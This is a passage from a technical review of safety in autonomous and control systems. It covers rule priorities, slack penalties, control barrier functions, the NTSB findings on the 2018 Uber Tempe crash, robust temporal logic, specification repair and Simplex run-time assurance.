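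Interests can also conflict over liability. A company that has to pay for the crashes it causes has a reason to rank avoiding fault above reducing severity, as in the test with the two oncoming vehicles. The passengers may care more about the speed of the impact, while the people in the opposite lane may object to a car swerving into them to reduce it. If a regulator doesn't specify which rule takes priority, it in effect lets the company decide.

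The public may not agree on a single order either. Chang and colleagues checked their rulebook against a public dataset of people's preferences between driving trajectories and found that it aligns well with human judgments. But an order that matches most people's choices can still conflict with what others want. A passenger who is late for work may rank progress above a wide clearance, while a cyclist beside the car may want the opposite.

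*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) suggests that studies of drivers or local data could help fill in the missing priorities. This could help a car fit in with local customs, but the car may also learn unsafe habits, such as passing cyclists too closely in a city where most drivers do.

A published order of rules doesn't fully determine how a car behaves, because the company must also choose how to score violations. Chang and colleagues show that a clearance rule can use either the largest violation on a trip or the sum of all violations. Suppose one plan comes 0.5 m too close to a single vehicle, and another comes 0.2 m too close to each of ten vehicles. The second plan scores better by largest violation (0.2 against 0.5), but the first scores better by sum (0.5 against 2.0). A company could switch from one definition to the other without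 changing its published priorities.

Regulators could check the resulting behaviour with a test from *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021). The paper's controller first tries to satisfy all the rules. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group and works upwards until it finds a solution. A recorded trip fails the test if another trajectory would have violated the ranked rules less. The test assumes that the positions of all other road users are known throughout the trip, which the car could not have known at the time. Investigators would therefore still have to establish whether the car could have found the better trajectory with the information it had.

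## How can a second safety limit hold after the first is crossed?

Ranking the rules determines which one a car breaks first, but it doesn't limit by how much. A car that has come closer than 5 m to the vehicle ahead still must not touch it, and engineers can build that second limit into the controller. The simplest methods let the controller cross the first limit but penalize it for doing so.

### The price of crossing a limit

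Suppose a controller chooses a braking effort *u* to minimise *u*², because gentle braking is more comfortable, but safety requires *u* ≥ 1. The best choice is then *u* = 1. To soften the limit, the designer adds a slack variable *s* ≥ 0 and requires only *u* + *s* ≥ 1. The designer also penalises slack, and the result depends on the shape of that penalty.

With a squared penalty, *p* × *s*², the controller minimises *u*² + *p*(1 − *u*)², so it chooses *u* = *p*/(1 + *p*), which is always below 1. With a linear penalty, *p* × *s*, it minimises *u*² + *p*(1 − *u*), so it chooses *u* = *p*/2 while *p* is below 2, and *u* = 1 once *p* is 2 or more.

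| Weight *p* | Effort with squared penalty | Effort with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

A squared penalty is almost zero for a tiny violation, so the controller always breaks the limit slightly, even though it could keep it. A linear penalty grows at its full rate from the start. At *u* = 1, easing off the brakes lowers *u*² at a rate of 2, so with a penalty weight of 2 or more, any violation adds more to the penalty than it removes from *u*². Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. *ElastiQP* (2026), which presents an optimisation solver for robots, gives the general condition. If the robot can satisfy all the constraints, and each penalty weight is higher than the rate at which relaxing that constraint would lower the objective, the slack stays at zero and the solution doesn't change.

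Suppose worn brakes can deliver no more than *u* = 0.8. The original problem then has no solution, but the softened one does. With a linear penalty and *p* = 2, the controller brakes at 0.8 and uses 0.2 of slack, the smallest violation possible. The same formula therefore keeps the limit when the brakes are good and comes as close as possible when they are worn. In larger problems the violation may slightly exceed the minimum. It approaches the minimum as the weight grows, as *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for building controllers.

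In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, then measures the state and plans again. A disturbance can push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies every constraint. Scokaert and Rawlings (1999) discussed two remedies. In the first, the controller finds the earliest time from which it can satisfy the constraints again, and ignores them until then. This ends the violation as soon as possible, but the violation may be large in the meantime. In the second, the designer softens the constraints and penalises violations. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) applied exact penalties to this second approach in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

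Choosing the weight is hard because the threshold changes with the situation. If safety required *u* ≥ 3, the threshold would be 6, and a controller with a weight of 2 would brake at only 1, even though it could have braked at 3. The designer therefore needs a weight above the highest threshold the system will face. But *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows with an example that a very large linear term can also do harm.

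When several limits are soft, the shape of the penalty also determines how the controller divides the violation among them. Suppose a car has to give up a total of 2 m of clearance, split between a wall and a cyclist. A squared penalty favours taking 1 m from each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A linear penalty with equal weights gives the same total for any split. Squared penalties tend to spread small violations over many constraints (*Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections*, 2026). A designer may not want that if one of the constraints protects a person.

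None of these penalties sets a maximum violation, but the designer can add one by capping the slack. In an example from *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), a product's concentration should stay below 2.4 mol per litre. The controller may exceed this soft limit by only a limited amount, which sets a hard outer limit. However, the outer limit can also become infeasible, and then the solver again finds no solution. Both limits apply only to the model's predictions, so a disturbance can still push the real system past them.

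### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts the system before it reaches the limit. As before, *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must choose commands that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ × *h*,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Suppose *h* is the gap to the car ahead minus 5 m, and γ is 0.5 per second. With 4 m to spare, the gap may shrink at up to 2 m/s. With 1 m to spare, it may shrink at only 0.5 m/s, and at the edge it may not shrink at all, which is Nagumo's condition. If the car is already 1 m too close, *h* is −1 and the gap must grow by at least 0.5 m/s. The inequality therefore includes a simple form of recovery.

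A function *h* qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has a command that satisfies the inequality. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, add that Nagumo's test is reliable only if *h* has a nonzero slope at the edge of the set. If *h* were the cube of the spare gap, its rate of change at the edge would be zero at any speed, so the car would pass the test even while driving through the limit.

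Real actuators often can't satisfy the inequality. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barrier functions from recorded data, notes that the standard guarantees generally assume unlimited actuators, so it adds a slack term with a squared penalty. By the calculation above, this penalty produces a little slack whenever the filter has to change the planned command, even if the full constraint was feasible. The constraint is therefore relaxed more often than the paper says, since it describes the slack as used only when strictly necessary. In the paper's experiments, the slack stayed close to zero.

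*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) adds slack more selectively, only to the constraints that make the control problem infeasible. When its uncrewed boats drift too close together in wind and currents, a heavy penalty makes them separate quickly.

*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that slack ensures that the solver returns a command, but not that the command is safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits its safety claims to cases where the slack is zero or has a known bound.

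A known bound on the slack provides a second limit. Suppose γ is 3 per second and the slack never exceeds 1.5 m/s. When the car is 0.5 m too close, the original inequality requires the gap to grow at 1.5 m/s. The slack can at most cancel that requirement, so the gap can't shrink further. A car that starts at least 5 m away, as the original limit requires, will therefore never get closer than 4.5 m. The bound is difficult to prove because a heavy penalty discourages slack but doesn't cap it.

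### A constraint that stiffens like a spring

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, put both limits into one constraint. In their example, an object moves along a line towards a target at 0 m, with a wall in the way at 1 m. The object should stay in the primary safe set, which is 3 m or beyond. The failsafe set is the region between 1 m and 3 m, where the object is in danger but hasn't crashed.

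They rescale the position so that *h* = (*x* − 3)/2, which is 0 at the 3 m line and −1 at the wall. They then replace −γ × *h* in the barrier inequality with −γ × *h*/(*h* + 1). Near the 3 m line, *h* + 1 is close to 1, so the two versions are almost the same. Near the wall, *h* + 1 approaches zero, so the required response grows without limit.

The table compares the two rules for an object whose speed the controller can set directly, with γ at 3 per second.

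| Position | Standard rule | Stiffening rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Approach at up to 6 m/s | Approach at up to 3 m/s |
| 3 m | Do not approach | Do not approach |
| 2 m | Retreat at 3 m/s or more | Retreat at 6 m/s or more |
| 1.5 m | Retreat at 4.5 m/s or more | Retreat at 18 m/s or more |
| 1.1 m | Retreat at 5.7 m/s or more | Retreat at 114 m/s or more |

Suppose an unexpected current pushes the object towards the wall at 7 m/s. The standard rule never requires a retreat faster than 6 m/s before contact, so a controller that does only what the rule requires hits the wall. Under the stiffening rule, the object stops at about 1.9 m, where the required retreat matches the current. The drawback is that the stiffening rule also restricts the object on the safe side, where it can never approach faster than 6 m/s, however far away it is.

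Most machines can't change speed instantly. Their controllers command a force or an acceleration, which affects the position only after a delay. The standard method for such systems is an exponential control barrier function, which accounts for speed as well as position. With Moon and colleagues' settings, the object's acceleration away from the wall must be at least −2.25(*x* − 3) − 5*v*, where *v* is its velocity, negative when it approaches the wall. The first term acts like a spring attached to the 3 m line and the second like a damper.

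The method guarantees the 3 m limit only if the approach speed is initially at most 4.5 × (*x* − 3). Moon and colleagues started the object at 25 m/s from four positions. The table's value for the closest approach from 7 m is derived from their equations.

| Starting position | Highest speed the guarantee covers | Result at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | None | Hits the wall |
| 5 m | 9 m/s | Hits the wall |
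| 7 m | 18 m/s | Crosses the 3 m line and turns back at about 2 m |
| 10 m | 31.5 m/s | Stays beyond 3 m |

These collisions happened because the standard rule brakes too weakly as the object slows. Its deceleration starts at about 120 m/s², but nearly all of this comes from the damper, whose force fades as the object loses speed, and the spring is then too weak to stop the object in time. Weak actuators were not the cause, since Moon and colleagues set no limit on acceleration, and a constant deceleration of 78 m/s² from 5 m would have stopped the object just as it reached the wall.

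Moon and colleagues therefore stiffen the spring in the same way as before. Their proof treats the constraint as a mechanical system in which the damper removes some of the approaching object's kinetic energy and the spring stores the rest. Compressing the spring all the way to the wall would take infinite energy, so an object that enters the failsafe set at any finite speed must turn back before the wall and return to the 3 m line. If the damping is strong enough, the constraint also keeps a primary limit like that of the standard method, in which the required distance grows with speed.

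In the simulations, the object avoided the wall from both 2 m and 5 m. But the spring absorbs only about 37 joules per kilogram each time the remaining gap shrinks tenfold, and an object moving at 25 m/s has 312.5 joules per kilogram. With the lighter of the two damping settings and a start at 2 m, the damper can remove at most 50 joules per kilogram. The spring can absorb the rest only if the object comes within 50 nanometres of the wall, where the acceleration exceeds 300 million m/s².

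Moon and colleagues list much lower peak accelerations, from 200 to 5,500 m/s². They simulated the example in steps of one millisecond, which may have missed a much briefer peak. Even 200 m/s² is 25 times what the car in the earlier example can reach on a dry road.

The failsafe guarantee therefore depends on three assumptions: the model is exact, the controller satisfies the constraint at every instant, and the actuator can supply whatever force the constraint requires.

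### Infeasible physics and infeasible formulas

*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a controller may find no command that satisfies its barrier inequality. The infeasibility is intrinsic if, somewhere on the edge of the safe set, no available command can stop the system from leaving. It is representational if the system could stay inside, but the designer's choice of *h* or of the permitted rate makes the inequality impossible to satisfy at some states.

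One example of representational infeasibility is a system that drifts outwards from the centre of its safe set. The drift fades to nothing at the edge, so even a weak actuator can hold the system there. Partway out, however, the drift is too strong for the actuator to satisfy a strict limit on how fast *h* may fall. Doubling the permitted rate solves the problem without changing the safe set or the actuator. Replacing *h* = 1 − *x*² with 1 − *x*⁴ can also solve it. In one simulation, the system stayed safe throughout a period in which no control input could satisfy the strict limit.

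Lin and colleagues illustrated intrinsic infeasibility by simulating a robot that had to stay inside a corridor but was moving too fast towards one side. Changing the settings of the barrier inequality briefly gave the solver a feasible command again, but the robot still left the corridor. It also left when it braked as hard as possible from the start. The remedy is a smaller safe set based on stopping distance, as in the earlier braking example.

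Each kind of infeasibility calls for a different response. If the formula causes the problem, weakening the safety requirement gives up protection the system could have kept. If the physics causes it, adjusting the formula uses up time the system could have spent slowing down or switching to a weaker requirement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two apart may take as much computing as proving that a barrier function is valid, so designers will usually have to do it before deployment.

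### Why a barrier value doesn't measure safety

Only the sign of *h* has a fixed meaning. A larger *h* does not necessarily mean a safer state, so *h* falling below some positive number is not by itself a good reason to switch to a degraded mode. Lin and colleagues prove that a designer can change the value and slope of *h* to almost anything at any finite number of states inside the safe set and still have a valid barrier function for the same set.

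Two natural measures of a car's safety margin define the same safe set but disagree away from its boundary. One is the distance left over after full braking, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). The other is the speed the car could add and still stop in time, √(2*bd*) − *v*. Both are zero when the car can only just stop. The table uses a braking deceleration *b* of 8 m/s².

| Car | Spare distance | Spare speed |
|---|---|---|
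| 100 m from an obstacle at 38 m/s | 9.75 m | 2 m/s |
| 9 m from an obstacle at 4 m/s | 8 m | 8 m/s |

The first car is safer if safety is measured by spare distance, but the second is safer if it is measured by spare speed. A rule such as "step down when *h* is below 5" would affect neither car if *h* is the first function, but would put the fast car in a degraded mode if *h* is the second. Lin and colleagues point out that the same problem affects reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding it. If the reward increases with *h*, the controller may learn to prefer states closer to the edge of the safe set.

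They propose a different measure, invariance authority demand. It is the share of the actuator's full strength that the system needs to stay inside the safe set at the worst point on the set's edge. Suppose a designer defines a car's safe set by assuming wet-road braking of 5 m/s². On a dry road the car can brake at 8 m/s², so the demand is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The brakes could lose more than a third of their strength and the car could still stay in the set. If the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², the demand is 125 per cent, and the designer has to provide stronger brakes or choose a smaller safe set, in which the car keeps longer gaps.

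This number doesn't depend on which function represents the set, but it describes the set as a whole, not how close a particular car is to danger. Lin and colleagues argue that no single measure suits every purpose.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 72 km/h. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

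According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman the car struck 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have helped show that she was crossing. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

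The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the software did in an emergency:

1. It classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.
2. It then suppressed its planned braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over.
3. If the collision was still avoidable within those limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

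In Tempe, the software classified the collision as unavoidable and, 0.2 seconds before impact, took the second option in step 3. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. The software had a requirement to avoid collisions, but no weaker requirement to reduce the impact speed when it couldn't avoid one.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to respond to emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

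The collision was unavoidable only within the limits Uber had set. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. The table gives rough estimates of the effect of braking from that moment, assuming there was no other delay and the woman was still in the car's path.

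| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 37 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.5 m short |

Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably not have stopped in time. But an impact at 37 km/h has about a third of the energy of one at 63 km/h. The estimates also show that allowing the software to brake for a gentler impact would not have been enough by itself, because after the one-second delay, the limit of 5 m/s³ would have let the brakes add only 1 m/s² of deceleration before impact.

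The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing the car would have given her time to move out of its path. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h.

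After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 m/s³. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms. However, it had resumed testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, so its experience there doesn't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at the speed of the Tempe crash.

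## What is still guaranteed when the environment breaks the design assumptions?

Uber's engineers relied on an operator to respond to emergencies, and in Tempe that assumption was false. Mathematical proofs of safety also depend on assumptions. They usually show that if an assumption about the surroundings holds, then a guarantee about the system holds. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

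In ordinary logic, the statement "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" is false only when the assumption is true and the guarantee is false. Once the assumption fails, the statement is true whatever the system does. Suppose engineers prove that a car always stays in its lane if the lane markings are always visible. If snow then hides the markings for one second, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the car's behavior. The car may well behave sensibly in practice, but it could also leave its lane and never return, even with clear markings for the rest of the trip.

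### Building a controller from assumptions

Reactive synthesis software builds a controller from an assume-guarantee specification. It treats the task as a game between the environment and the system. At each step the environment sets the inputs, such as whether the markings are visible, and the system responds with its outputs. The specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that satisfies the guarantees in every environment the assumptions allow, and that strategy becomes the controller. Otherwise the environment has a counter-strategy that forces the system to break a guarantee.

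The standard language for these specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which applies "always" and "eventually" to a sequence of discrete steps. Synthesis from LTL can take doubly exponential time, which is impractical for many systems. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) therefore uses a restricted form called GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1). A GR(1) specification describes how the environment and the system may start, which steps each may take, and what each must do infinitely often. Synthesis time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the game, although each extra yes-or-no variable doubles that number.

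The version of GR(1) that Georgescu and colleagues use slightly narrows the logical gap. The system must obey its step-by-step rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own, so it cannot break a rule now because the environment will break one later. But a single breach by the environment still releases the system from those rules for the rest of the run.

Synthesis also gives engineers a reason to assume too much. An extra assumption can make an unrealisable specification realisable, so engineers may add one whether or not it describes the real environment.

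### Five grades of "always"

*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) partly addresses this problem by changing the logic. In ordinary LTL, "always *p*" is false whether *p* fails once or never holds. Robust LTL gives "always *p*" one of five grades, each written as four binary digits. The digits show, in order, whether *p* holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. Each condition implies those after it, so only five combinations are possible.

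With grades, the statement "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is fully satisfied only when the guarantee's grade is at least as high as the assumption's. For the car, this gives the following requirements.

| Grade | When the markings are visible | When the car must be in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | At every step | At every step |
| 0111 | At all but finitely many steps | At all but finitely many steps |
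| 0011 | Infinitely often, but also hidden infinitely often | Infinitely often |
| 0001 | At only finitely many steps | At least once |
| 0000 | Never | No requirement |

Suppose snow hides the markings only at steps 10, 11 and 12, so the assumption has grade 0111. If a car leaves its lane at step 10, returns at step 50 and then stays there, the guarantee also has grade 0111, and the run satisfies the statement in robust LTL. If the car leaves at step 10 and never returns, the guarantee has only grade 0001, and the run violates the statement. Ordinary LTL accepts both runs. When a run violates the statement, robust LTL gives the statement the guarantee's grade, here 0001, so an engineer can still see how much of the guarantee held.

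A controller that fully satisfies the robust statement satisfies four ordinary implications, one for each digit. Like the relaxation lattice, these implications pair each weaker condition with a weaker specification. But the designer writes only the original formula, and the weaker versions follow from the logic.

At grade 0111, "every request is eventually granted" weakens to "if requests keep coming forever, so do grants", which computer scientists call strong fairness. A request can then go unanswered only if requests eventually stop.

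The extra grades make verification require more computation. To verify a system against an LTL formula with *n* distinct parts, software builds an automaton whose size can grow as 2ⁿ, or as 5ⁿ for robust LTL. With ten parts, these bounds are about 1,000 and 9.8 million. In *Being Correct Is Not Enough*, Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) found a large fragment of robust LTL with a bound of 3ⁿ, or about 59,000 for ten parts. In their experiments, verification within this fragment required relatively little more computation than for LTL. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time for both LTL and robust LTL.

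### What the grades leave out

Robust LTL distinguishes only between no violations, finitely many and infinitely many. A car that leaves its lane for a second and one that leaves it for an hour get the same grade if both eventually return for good. The car may leave its lane long after the snow has gone, as long as it does so only finitely often. Every real trip ends after finitely many steps, so the grades alone limit neither the number nor the length of its lane departures.

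The number of failed assumptions also makes no difference in this logic, because a set of assumptions gets the grade of its worst member. If a car's designers assume that both the markings and the satellite signal are always available, a brief loss of either permits the same weakening as a brief loss of both.

Other methods do count violations. Anevlavis and colleagues describe one that limits the system's violations to *k* times the environment's. It requires the designer to supply functions that count the errors, which robust LTL does not need.

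Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, added deadlines, so their combined logic can require an event within *k* steps instead of just "eventually". In one example, two machines should always synchronise again within *k* steps. At grade 0111, they need to do so only from some point on. At 0011 they only have to synchronise infinitely often, and at 0001 only once, so the deadline has no effect at these two grades. Neider and colleagues had to leave out implication to keep the logic decidable, so an engineer cannot use it to directly write the statement that needed repair, "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds".

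### Taking advantage of a kinder environment

Tabuada and Neider's synthesis method finds a strategy that achieves at least a chosen grade against the worst possible environment, but that strategy may do no better when the environment is less hostile. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, developed adaptive strategies that do better in those cases.

In one of their games, the system should keep *p* true at every step, but the best grade it can guarantee is 0011. On one route it passes a junction where the environment chooses the next move. If the environment chooses badly, the system can move to a position where *p* stays true forever, which raises the grade to 0111. An adaptive strategy makes that move, whereas an ordinary strategy may return to the start because doing so still achieves 0011.

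To build such a strategy, the software solves one game in advance for each grade. At run time, the controller tracks the moves so far, determines the highest grade it can still force, and follows the strategy for that grade. The grade can rise at most four times. It never falls, because each strategy allows for the environment's worst moves. The computation takes doubly exponential time, as does ordinary LTL synthesis.

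An adaptive strategy may still avoid the junction, so the environment has no chance to make a bad move. Nayak and colleagues also define strongly adaptive strategies, which steer the game toward such chances, but some games have no strongly adaptive strategy.

The guarantee that the grade never falls applies only to moves included in the game. If the designers of an underwater vehicle leave thruster failures out of the game, no strategy accounts for them. The game is itself an assumption about the environment, and robust LTL does not grade violations of that assumption.

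### Repairing the bus arbiter

Georgescu and colleagues keep the ordinary logic and rewrite the specification after a violation. Their main example is an arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a communication bus on a chip. Two components, called masters, share the bus, and a third party can lock it. The arbiter has four rules:

1. If master 1 requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
2. If master 2 requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
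3. While the bus is locked, neither master has access.
4. The two masters never have access at the same time.

No arbiter can guarantee all four if the bus might stay locked forever, because a waiting request would never get access. The designers therefore assume that the bus is always active, meaning never locked. This assumption breaks when somebody locks the bus in operation.

According to Georgescu and colleagues, an earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues (2023) dropped both the assumption and rule 3. The new specification is realisable, but it allows the arbiter to give a master access to a locked bus.

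The designers can make a smaller change by weakening "the bus is always active" to "the bus always becomes active again". The arbiter then waits while the bus is locked and can serve the masters in turn whenever it is active, so every request eventually gets access and all four rules hold. This repair changes the form of the requirement by inserting "eventually", whereas Chu and Garlan's method adjusts the numbers in an STL requirement.

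### Learning a repair

The software of Georgescu and colleagues searches for such repairs automatically. It weakens a rule in one of three ways:

- **Add a condition.** "If the water is high, run the pump" becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, run the pump".
- **Add an alternative.** "The bus is active" becomes "the bus is active, or there are no requests and no grants".
- **Insert "eventually".** "The bus is always active" becomes "the bus always becomes active again".

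The search alternates between a learner, which proposes weaker rules, and a checker, which tests whether a controller exists for them:

1. The software finds the assumptions that the observed run broke, and the learner proposes weaker versions that accept the run.
2. The checker tests each version with the original guarantees. If any of them is realisable, the guarantees stay as they are.
3. If none is, the checker extracts a counter-strategy and a short run in which it defeats the system. The learner then weakens the guarantees enough to accept that run, and the checker tests the result. This repeats until the software has explored every remaining branch.
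4. The software discards the less preferred solutions and merges the rest if it can.

The search always ends, because a finite set of yes-or-no variables allows only finitely many different weakenings.

If two solutions have the same assumptions, the software prefers the one with stronger guarantees, and if they have the same guarantees, it prefers the one with stronger assumptions. When neither set of guarantees is stronger than the other, the software keeps both solutions and leaves the choice to a person, much as a partial rulebook leaves some pairs of rules unranked.

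The preference for strong assumptions is unusual, because engineers normally want the weakest assumptions that support a guarantee, so that it holds in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that weakening too far after one observation can lose a guarantee later. In their example, the assumption "always *a*" is weakened to either "always *a* or *b*" or "always eventually *a*", and either option keeps every guarantee. The run they list breaks "always *a* or *b*", because *a* and *b* are both false in it, but a run in which *a* fails while *b* holds would fit both options. Suppose the software chooses one option after such a run, and a later run breaks it. If the software can only weaken assumptions, the next assumption must allow the new run and every run the first option allowed. The strongest GR(1) assumption they found that covers both options is "always eventually *a* or *b*",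 and with it the guarantees are no longer realisable. Starting with a stronger assumption keeps both options available for longer.

### Results on five case studies

Georgescu and colleagues compared the learner with a simple method that removes the broken assumptions and then drops as few guarantees as possible. The counts in the table include every candidate specification the learner explored.

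| Case study | Candidates explored | Guarantee lost by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, one road | 12 | The road keeps becoming clear |
| Traffic lights, two roads | 21 | None |
| Lift | 21 | None |
| Bus arbiter | 831 | No access while the bus is locked |
| Mine pump | 4,571 | Pump out high water, or stop the pump when there is methane |

By their criteria, the learned specification was better in all five cases. The benefit is clear for the arbiter and the single traffic light, where learning kept a guarantee that removal lost. For the lift and the two roads, removal lost no guarantees, and the learned versions rank higher only because they keep stronger assumptions. An engineer could reasonably prefer removal in those cases because it gives the same guarantees in more environments.

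The mine pump result is worse than its ranking suggests. The pump must run when the water is high, but running it when methane is present could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but in the observed run they did, while the pump was off. Georgescu and colleagues report that learning preserved every guarantee. But the specification they list weakens the methane rule, so the pump may keep running if high water and methane are both present at the next step. It also assumes that the two never occur together while the pump is running.

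The controller sets the pump, so it can make that assumption false. Suppose high water and methane appear together and the pump stays off. The water rule then requires the pump to run at the next step, but the methane rule requires it to be off unless high water and methane are both still present. If they are not, the controller cannot obey both rules. It can avoid this conflict only by starting the pump as soon as high water and methane appear together, which breaks the assumption and releases the controller from its guarantees. The specification therefore steers the controller towards running the pump when doing so could cause an explosion.

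Georgescu and colleagues also give a safer repair, which keeps the methane rule and requires the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. Assumptions can reasonably mention the controller's outputs, for example by stating that running the pump lowers the water. But engineers have to check that the controller cannot satisfy the specification by breaking its own assumptions.

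Georgescu and colleagues say that the search is too slow to use while a system is running, although the paper gives numbers of candidates instead of running times. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a framework that can detect a broken assumption during a task, relax it to accept what the robot observed, and acquire new skills so that the robot can finish. New skills can make the original task achievable again, whereas with a fixed set of actions, the designers would have to weaken the guarantee.

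### What one violation can show

The observed arbiter run consists of a single step in which the bus was locked and neither master had made a request. Many explanations fit this step. For example, the bus might always become active again, it might lock only when neither master is requesting it, or it might eventually lock permanently.

The learned specification assumes the first two of these, although the first alone would have been enough for all four rules. If a master makes a request while the bus is locked, the second assumption fails and the arbiter's guarantees lapse again. Strong assumptions allow more options for later repairs, but they also fail more often. Each failure leaves the system without guarantees until a new controller is ready, which may be tolerable for a chip but could result in a crash for a car.

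The assumption "the bus always becomes active again" has a different weakness, because no finite observation can disprove it. A bus that has been locked for an hour might still become active a moment later. The arbiter could therefore satisfy its specification while a master waits indefinitely. An assumption with a deadline, such as "active again within 100 steps", would be testable and let engineers calculate a maximum wait. None of the learner's three kinds of change produces a deadline, so an engineer would have to add one.

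Robust LTL doesn't require choosing an explanation, because one controller covers every grade. But after a few seconds of snow, nobody can tell whether the markings will be hidden finitely or infinitely often, and therefore which row of the table applies to the car.

Georgescu and colleagues suggest using their method before deployment by predicting likely violations and preparing a repaired specification for each. Engineers would then have time to examine the repairs and reject one like the mine pump's. The system would still have no prepared specification for a violation that nobody predicted.

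## What tells a system to step down, and when may it step back up?

A degraded mode helps only if the system enters it in time. A run-time monitor checks the system as it operates and determines when the current mode is no longer safe enough. The monitor or a person must later determine when the problem has passed. Stepping down too late can cause an accident, and stepping back up too soon can make the system switch repeatedly between modes.

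### A capable controller with a simple backup

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which switches between two controllers. One performs well but is too complex to verify, and the other is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the combination has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a set of slides from a US Air Force research programme, traces Simplex to work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The wider family of such designs is now called run-time assurance. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated new controller and a backup based on the older 747's.

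The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. A monitor can often predict the state that a neural network's command will lead to, even though it usually can't tell whether the command is the right one. The main controller may carry out the command if the fallback could recover from that state. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

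Simplex gives up performance to keep the safety requirement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to offer the same functions as the main controller. A car's fallback might only brake. Because Simplex keeps the safety requirement fixed, it cannot help once that requirement is infeasible, as it was for the car on the wet road.

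### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose a car's fallback controller brakes at 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop, but the monitor must trigger the fallback before an obstacle is that close because braking doesn't start at once. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car may cross the threshold just after a check. If the computation then takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.15 seconds to respond, the total delay *T* can reach 0.3 seconds, and a faulty main controller might accelerate the car throughout.

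If the car's speed is *v*, its greatest acceleration *a* and its braking *b*, the monitor has to switch while the distance is still at least

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

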